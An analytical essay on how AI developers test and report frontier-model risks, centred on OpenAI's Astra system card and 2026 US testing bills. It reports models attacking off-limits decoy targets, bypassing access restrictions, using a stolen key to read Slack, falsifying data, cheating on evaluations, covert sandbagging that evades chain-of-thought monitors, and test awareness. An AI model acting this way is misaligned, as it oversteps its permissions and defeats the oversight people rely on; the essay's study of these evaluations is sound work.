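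Safeguard results depend heavily on who chose the questions. In OpenAI's own test, the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests and 97% of those that could serve good or harmful ends. In SecureBio's test, a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different requests, and a request the model answers isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the safeguards were almost perfect.

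OpenAI did not publish the three detailed attack scenarios it uses to check these safeguards, because each describes a particular pathogen and attacker. It shared them with a few trusted outside parties and asked for feedback.

### Cyberattack

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

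OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

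Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, found a large improvement too. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" group.

These findings are compatible, because a failed attack shows only that the model did not succeed with the time, tools and instructions it had. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and more than a day to work, and a success under those conditions shows that it has the ability. OpenAI treats capability scores as a lower bound because better prompting or more time might reveal more ability.

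In this case OpenAI's own test produced the more alarming result, and the company accepted the stricter rating. That admission deserves slightly less weight than most, because skill at finding software flaws is also a selling point for customers who want to defend their systems.

OpenAI withheld the names of the products, the detailed configurations and the workings of the attacks, because some systems may still be unpatched. It also had four private firms try to jailbreak the model's safeguards, and says that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. It doesn't name the firms in its account of this work, so readers can't ask them whether they agree. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and it added protections against them.

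A developer can also reduce the danger before testing starts. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's limited ability in offensive cyber and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training.

### Loss of control

OpenAI gives no High or Critical rating for loss of control. It ran behavioural tests and concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In one test, testers gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a decoy, a second target that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In another, the models ran into a warning or access restriction while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

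OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let each model produce the next turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but some of it could come from the monitor. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the monitor would probably flag less of Astra's misbehaviour. This problem affects the decoy test less, because that test checks what the model did.

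Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo warned that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had little time for testing and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. In different simulations, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside the scope of its task.

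The short overview OpenAI published on launch day does not mention any of this outside work on alignment. In it, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned but also discloses that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the full card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. People who read only the overview got a more confident account than the evidence supports.

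xAI's reports offer a simpler contrast. Anyone can compare the 49% lying rate it reported for Grok 4.1 Thinking with its own limit of 50%. OpenAI's account of Astra is far more informative, but it has no equivalent line that would tell a reader when misbehaviour had become too common to release the model. xAI's number is easy to check partly because it covers only one kind of dishonesty.

### Automated AI research

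OpenAI also tests whether a model could speed up AI research enough to create new risks. It gave Astra 41 bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra solved 78%. It also tested whether Astra could train small language models more efficiently and write faster code for OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the High level in this area.

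This conclusion would be the hardest of the four for outsiders to check. The test uses bugs from private research, so nobody else can rerun it, and OpenAI reports no outside evaluation of Astra's research ability.

An outside evaluation would not necessarily settle the question, because it may depend partly on the developer's own numbers. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and concluded that it could not fully automate AI research. But METR did not consider its own measurement robust, so it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

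Anthropic says its system cards analyse only "some dimensions of risk", in particular capabilities that may be dangerous as well as useful. Its periodic risk report goes further, so someone trying to judge the danger of a Claude model needs both documents.

### What a developer can safely publish

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. Test scores are rarely much of a hazard. A would-be attacker who learns that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful requests knows that some requests get through, but not which ones or how to use the answers. Methods are usually safe to publish too, including the number of questions, the grading rules and how experts set the baseline.

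Test questions are different, because a good question about a failed experiment with a dangerous virus, together with its answer, teaches readers something about how to make the experiment work. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, since later models may be trained on them and score well from memory instead of skill.

Astra may have seen material from ExploitBench during training. The test is a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra scored 100% even when it did very little reasoning. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it recalled from a later year. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated and built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

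Keeping test questions secret protects the accuracy of a test as well as public safety, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI found one in a private test of protein binding. The test gave the model five candidate proteins without telling it that only one would work. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test's computer environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed by reading records of what the models had done, and it has retired the test. A developer that keeps its questions private could let an outside expert inspect them, and could also publish a few harmless examples itself.

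Developers should eventually publish some of the details they withhold. Details of a software flaw, unlike those of how to build a biological weapon, become safe to publish once the maintainers fix the flaw and most users install the update. OpenAI could then name the browser that Astra broke into, and outsiders could compare its account with the public record of the flaw. If a developer says when it expects to release withheld details, readers can hold it to that date.

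Other omissions protect the company more than the public. A company may have good commercial reasons to hide its training methods or the name of a contractor, but it shouldn't present them as public safety reasons. Readers can judge omissions better if the developer gives the reason for each one.

### Reporting standards and transparency scores

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people perform on the same test. They should also say how the results affected their decision. The standard includes a three-page template, which makes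 it harder for developers to claim that following it takes too much work.

OpenAI's four tests for novices do well by these criteria, because OpenAI describes the questions, the human baselines and how it handles refusals. Its tests for experts do less well, because predicting protein mutations is only loosely related to building a new weapon and the thresholds are provisional. OpenAI acknowledges both weaknesses.

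A company can also name a test without giving its result. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), criticizes Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro and parts of Anthropic's reporting for this. Leaving out the result is in one way worse than not mentioning the test, because a reader who skims may assume the model passed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle.

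Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and companies in 2025. The index also covers much more than safety testing, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. A company could gain many points by describing its data and still publish safety tests that nobody can interpret. The index is therefore better evidence of a company's general openness than of whether a particular system card supports its conclusion.

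### How a scoring choice changes the result

METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated.

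| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rule for scoring cheating therefore determines whether the model has reached the 50% line on tasks of that length.

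None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out, in this case, left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR published all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. That was more useful than publishing only the 11.3-hour figure, which would have given readers no way to tell how unreliable it was.

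OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge in biology has the same problem with refusals. Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right. Leaving them out would give about 86%, assuming refusals account for the whole gap between the two published scores. The threshold was 80%, so Astra falls below it only if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI chose the highest score, which is the cautious choice when testing for a dangerous capability.

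A grading rule can also penalise an answer that its designers didn't anticipate. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's explanation of a customer-service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to refuse requests to change a booking. The model found a loophole in the policy that let it help the customer, and the test scored this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but someone worried about models that get round restrictions could reasonably see it as a warning sign. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the behaviour was good.

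METR worked under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

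### What no failures in 300 trials means

A safeguard that never fails in 300 trials could still have a failure rate well above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the safeguard fails no more than about once in 100 uses. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

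When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Apollo ran a version of its research task 20,000 times with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified the data. That puts the limit at 0.015%, or at most 150 failures in a million uses. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that failures happen at most once in a million uses.

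The calculation assumes that each trial is a fair sample of how people will use the model. Three hundred versions of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300, because a model that handles the first version well will probably handle the rest. Real users will also make requests that no tester thought of. OpenAI makes a similar point about its decoy test, which used only two planted targets in unusually difficult hacking exercises.

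A low failure rate is more serious when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A report that gave only the success rate per attempt would make both models look safer against a persistent attacker than they are.

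### When the model recognises the test

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

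In 2026, Apollo measured how often a model mentioned in its own reasoning that it was being tested. Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. The rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

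OpenAI tried to correct for this by looking only at tasks where neither model showed any awareness of being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, which suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the correction works only if awareness appears in what the models write. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use without verbalizing it. Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contains when a user asks it to, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention testing is weaker evidence that Astra hasn't detected the test.

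The effect on a reader's confidence could be large. The invented independent test from earlier passes 95 of 100 safe models and 20 of 100 unsafe ones. If unsafe models recognised the test half the time and always behaved well when they did, it would pass 60 of the 100 unsafe models. A pass would then raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to only 61%, instead of 83%. Nobody knows whether real models behave this way. Awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is, since a model might do something reckless in a test because it believes that nothing there is real.

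A related weakness of capability tests is that a model could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result does not show that it sandbagged on its own initiative.

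In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model that misbehaved much less in its tests and whose reasoning was harder to monitor. These results don't show whether the model was better aligned or had learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

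### What an outsider needs to check a conclusion

A reader should be able to start from the published results and work out whether the developer's conclusion follows. For each important test, that requires the report to include:

1. **The version tested.** The developer should say which safeguards were switched on and how the tested version differed from the one it released.
2. **The raw counts.** These should include the number of different tasks, the attempts at each one, and how many ended in success, failure, refusal or cheating. Readers can then apply a different scoring rule.
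3. **The threshold and its origin.** The developer should fix the threshold before it sees the results, and explain how people or earlier models performed.
4. **The uncertainty.** A result of zero failures needs an upper limit beside it, and the report should say how closely the test resembled real use.
5. **Evaluation awareness.** The report should say how often the model appeared to recognise the test, how the developer measured this, and whether the result changes without those cases.
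6. **The tester's independence.** Readers need to know who ran the test, how long they had, what they could see, and whether the developer could edit or block their findings.
7. **The omissions.** The developer should list what kind of material it removed, why, and which outsiders have seen it.
8. **The decision rule.** The report should say what result would have delayed or stopped the release.

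The Astra card meets many of these requirements for biology and cybersecurity. It is weakest on the last requirement when it covers loss of control. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but sets no level of misbehaviour that would have stopped the release. Improving on GPT-5.6 Sol is a low standard, because that model attacked the decoy in more than half of OpenAI's tests.

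Even a report that met all eight would let outsiders check only the developer's reasoning. They would still have to trust that the counts were accurate and that the developer had not left out a test that went badly. To check that, someone independent has to see the original records.

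## The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing, and what their authors already do

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. Both companies want Congress to require safety tests of the most capable models and to make developers publish the results. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a release if the results show it is dangerous, but OpenAI wants a compulsory government test that would not give the government that power.

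The table compares Anthropic's terms with those in OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FLOP are the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its scale. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
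| Who must comply | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Large frontier developers, with the government test only for "the most capable" models; no figures |
| Risks tested | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement |
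| Who tests | The developer, with a review by at least one independent evaluator | The developer, then CAISI before release, plus a yearly outside audit |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, system card at major releases, risk report every six months, evaluator's review | Safety framework, transparency reports at no stated interval, CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
| Who may redact | The developer, which must note what kind of material it removed; the evaluator comments on the cuts | The developer; nobody has the job of checking |
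| Who can block a release | A government agency, directly or through a court | Nobody |
| Effect on state law | Congress may override it only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Congress should override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend changes to a model and leave the decision to the developer. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access this work needs. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the document far exceeded expectations, but that the details of implementation would matter a lot.

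OpenAI's plan would also make the government's findings public, which Anthropic's does not require. Anthropic's plan gives outside evaluators more freedom. They would have to protect confidential information such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise publicly criticize the risk report and the developer's conduct during the review. METR's agreement with OpenAI in June, under which OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report, would probably not meet that standard.

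Anthropic used to ask for much less. Its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called for published safety plans and system cards. It did not cover cyberattacks, require outside evaluators or let anyone block a release, and it gave companies 30 days to correct a violation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains the change. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and the company no longer thought transparency alone was enough.

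### Tests that nobody has built yet

Fatima Faisal Khan reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. She mainly objects that it reads as a list of duties, when most of them depend on methods and institutions that don't exist. For example, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until there is, a developer could choose an easy test for either risk and say it had complied.

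Some important terms have no definition either. The blueprint uses "severe risk" to decide what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and who is liable for harm, but never says what makes a risk severe. Khan compares the blueprint's duty to report a "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

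The July attack on Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The June blueprint calls for companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", which, read literally, would not have covered this attack. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident might not have covered the attack either. That definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some kinds of deception against the developer.

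OpenAI later asked for a wider duty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, said that developers should have to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation. This is a good change, and it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which a law copied from the June text would not have covered.

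Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it will measure. Khan warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she proposes that the methods be published and validated by independent experts, and that the public body decide the final wording.

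A House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects its main shortage to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer would automatically be allowed to release its model, so the test would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. She also asks why the blueprint relies on a new industry of private assessors when the US has only about five frontier developers, few enough that the government could assess them itself.

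Her most urgent warning is against canceling state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready. Congress could cancel the laws in a day, but the tests would take years to build. If the laws were canceled first, developers would face weaker rules than they do now.

Much of this criticism also applies to Anthropic. Its framework lets the developer choose its own evaluations, and lets an agency act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" without specifying how large a risk must be to count as significant. Anthropic concedes that mature independent evaluators do not yet exist, and suggests public funding, published standards and possibly licences to help the field grow.

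### How far each company follows its own proposal

The next table compares what each company asks for with what it was doing by autumn 2026. Several entries are based on the company's own account.

| Provision | Does its author follow it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** publish test results at release | Yes | It issues a system card with each new model family |
| **Anthropic:** publish a risk report every six months | Yes | It says it publishes one every three to six months |
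| **Anthropic:** have an independent evaluator review the report | Partly | Outside parties review the reports, but no public body sets standards for them |
| **Anthropic:** give an outside authority power to block a release | No | Its own leaders decide, and in February it dropped its promise to pause |
| **OpenAI:** test for severe risks and justify those that remain | Partly | It tested Astra widely, but named no level of misbehaviour that would have stopped the release |
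| **OpenAI:** publish transparency reports | Partly | It publishes detailed cards for its flagships, but released GPT-4.1 without one in 2025 |
| **OpenAI:** submit models to CAISI and publish the findings | Partly | It works with CAISI by agreement, and no law makes it publish what CAISI finds |
| **OpenAI:** undergo a yearly outside audit | Not yet shown | It promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator in September's White House Accord |

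Neither company would have to change much to meet the rules it proposes on testing and publication. OpenAI already discloses more about what it withholds than its blueprint would require. Its card for Astra describes several kinds of detail that it left out and gives reasons, while the blueprint would let a developer cut material without saying so.

OpenAI has also tightened its internal practice. Lehane says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use within the company, and that OpenAI monitored everything the model did, including its chain of thought. The Future of Life Institute's panel had asked for this earlier testing. But the claim comes from an OpenAI lobbying document, so it needs outside confirmation. Both companies have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who could provide it.

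Anthropic doesn't follow the provision that distinguishes its proposal from OpenAI's, an outside veto over releases. A company cannot give a government agency legal powers, but Anthropic could come closer than it has. For example, it could promise not to release a model if its independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, and sign a contract that made breaking the promise expensive. OpenAI is more consistent on this point only because it asks for less. It opposes an outside veto in law and does not accept one in practice.

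### The bills in Congress

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models and obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House had different doubts because it had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

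On 23 July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them and undergo annual audits, and the very largest would also face continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations".

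The bill goes further than OpenAI's blueprint because it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully defying one would be a crime, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

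On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane said the company expected to support any bill that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not name one. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He did not say who would have the power to enforce that, though OpenAI's blueprint had left deployment decisions to developers in June.

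Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it privately among members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill is weaker than both the framework and the FRONTIER Act on some important points.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
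|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; published standards and perhaps licences | Licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Registered with the Commerce Department; able to certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, directly or through a court | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review available | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
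| Danger required | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |
| State law | Overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Similar, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business interests ahead of safety. He objects that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in court, whatever an independent evaluator had found, and that the judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft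 has no provision for considering the harm of leaving it available.

Critics have also attacked the draft for allowing a suspension only if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the rival House bill defines a catastrophe with the same numbers. The House bill would also make the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so Anthropic isn't alone in wanting a single route.

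The larger difference is whether a model can stay in use while its suspension is disputed. Suppose an evaluator finds that a released model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, the Secretary could suspend the model and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge first, and the public might keep using the model until it did. Anthropic's draft therefore protects companies better against a baseless suspension but protects the public less well against a real danger.

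Anthropic has reason to fear a baseless suspension. The Pentagon banned the company in February. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic asked for a law that could block models, export restrictions forced it to cut off access to two of its own models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, says that Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

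The spokesperson was right that the draft carries out the June framework on the role of the courts, because the framework had listed court enforcement as one way to restrain the agency. But the draft does not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law. The company had said that Congress should do so only with a federal regime that matched the strongest measures in its framework, and the draft sets no standards for evaluators and never lets the Commerce Department set any.

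Hashim acknowledges that the draft has better provisions than the House bill on company security and on models that escape containment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

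None of these proposals had become law by December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

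Its next version may be stricter. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version in which federal law would set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text. The new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

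Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on another bill, about catastrophic risk. Any of these would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Should a developer go first?

Even with no federal law in force, a developer can follow much of its own proposal. The argument for doing so is that it shows the rule is workable, protects people in the meantime, and makes the company a more credible advocate.

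A company that has published several risk reports can tell legislators what they cost and how long they took, which makes it harder for opponents to call the requirement impossible. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint but thinks its transparency rules are the part Congress could set up fastest, because developers' published reports and existing laws can serve as templates.

However, a developer can propose a rule that matches what it already does. Anthropic says it already publishes risk reports as often as its framework would require. This shows that a rich company can produce two reports a year, but not that two are enough. A developer that wanted to prove its proposal workable would start with the parts nobody has tried, which in Anthropic's framework include assigning evaluators to developers at random.

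Testing can protect people whether or not a law requires it, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can withdraw voluntary protection at any time, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. One company's restraint also doesn't protect people from a rival's model. Developers could reduce the first problem by promising six months' notice before weakening any safeguard, so that the old rule would still apply to models already in testing.

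A company gains credibility by following a rule when doing so loses it customers or delays a release, because this shows that it takes the rule seriously. Otherwise, legislators learn little from its compliance. They can learn more from the bills it supports, because a law would still bind the company if its leaders changed their minds. That is why the October draft damaged Anthropic's credibility even though the company had not stopped publishing its reports.

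Voluntary testing could also weaken the demand for a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves to avoid regulation. In their model, campaigning for a law takes citizens time and money, and nobody campaigns if companies voluntarily do enough that the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the effort.

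Suppose a testing law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4, leaving a gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 7, a law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public then gains 7 without campaigning, instead of 6 with it. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which everyone gains in this way. They also found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had more members, and they took higher membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

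The public gains only if the companies keep doing what they offered. If they wait until interest in a law has faded and then cut the protection from 7 to 2, the public is worse off than if it had campaigned at the start, and it has to start campaigning again. Voluntary testing is a riskier substitute for law than voluntary investment in cleaner equipment, because a developer can drop a test between models, while a pollution filter is expensive to install and stays useful afterwards.

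There is little sign so far that voluntary testing has reduced demand for a law. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in how they voted for Congress, though many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than model testing. Members of both parties also proposed new safety bills in the months after the Hugging Face attack, while both companies were publishing long reports. If Maxwell and colleagues are right about what motivates companies, a stronger threat of legislation should make them test more in the meantime.

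### Do the proposals protect the companies that wrote them?

A company can also gain from a costly rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose an independent evaluation costs $10 million a year (an invented figure). That is 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules could start to apply, and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The larger company might welcome the rule even if the evaluation found nothing useful.

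Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and that a federal framework shouldn't entrench incumbents. Anthropic's framework sets revenue and spending thresholds that would exempt almost every start-up. OpenAI's blueprint gives no figures, so readers have to trust that it would protect smaller companies.

Khan objects that even a narrow rule works like a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up tries to reach the frontier. Whether that harms competition depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the tests. She finds two other advantages for established companies in OpenAI's plan. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation, which might leave them choosing among a few incumbents. Companies would also get legal certainty to share evaluation methods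 and best practices, which could help them coordinate in ways that competition law normally discourages.

These concerns are reasons to change the proposals, not to abandon testing. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. Congress could pay for a new developer's first evaluation from a fund that the largest companies finance, which fits Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding for evaluators. It could also allow competitors to share only information about specific threats, which cybersecurity law already protects. A developer that supported both changes would be easier to believe when it said it didn't want to keep rivals out.

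### When does testing pay?

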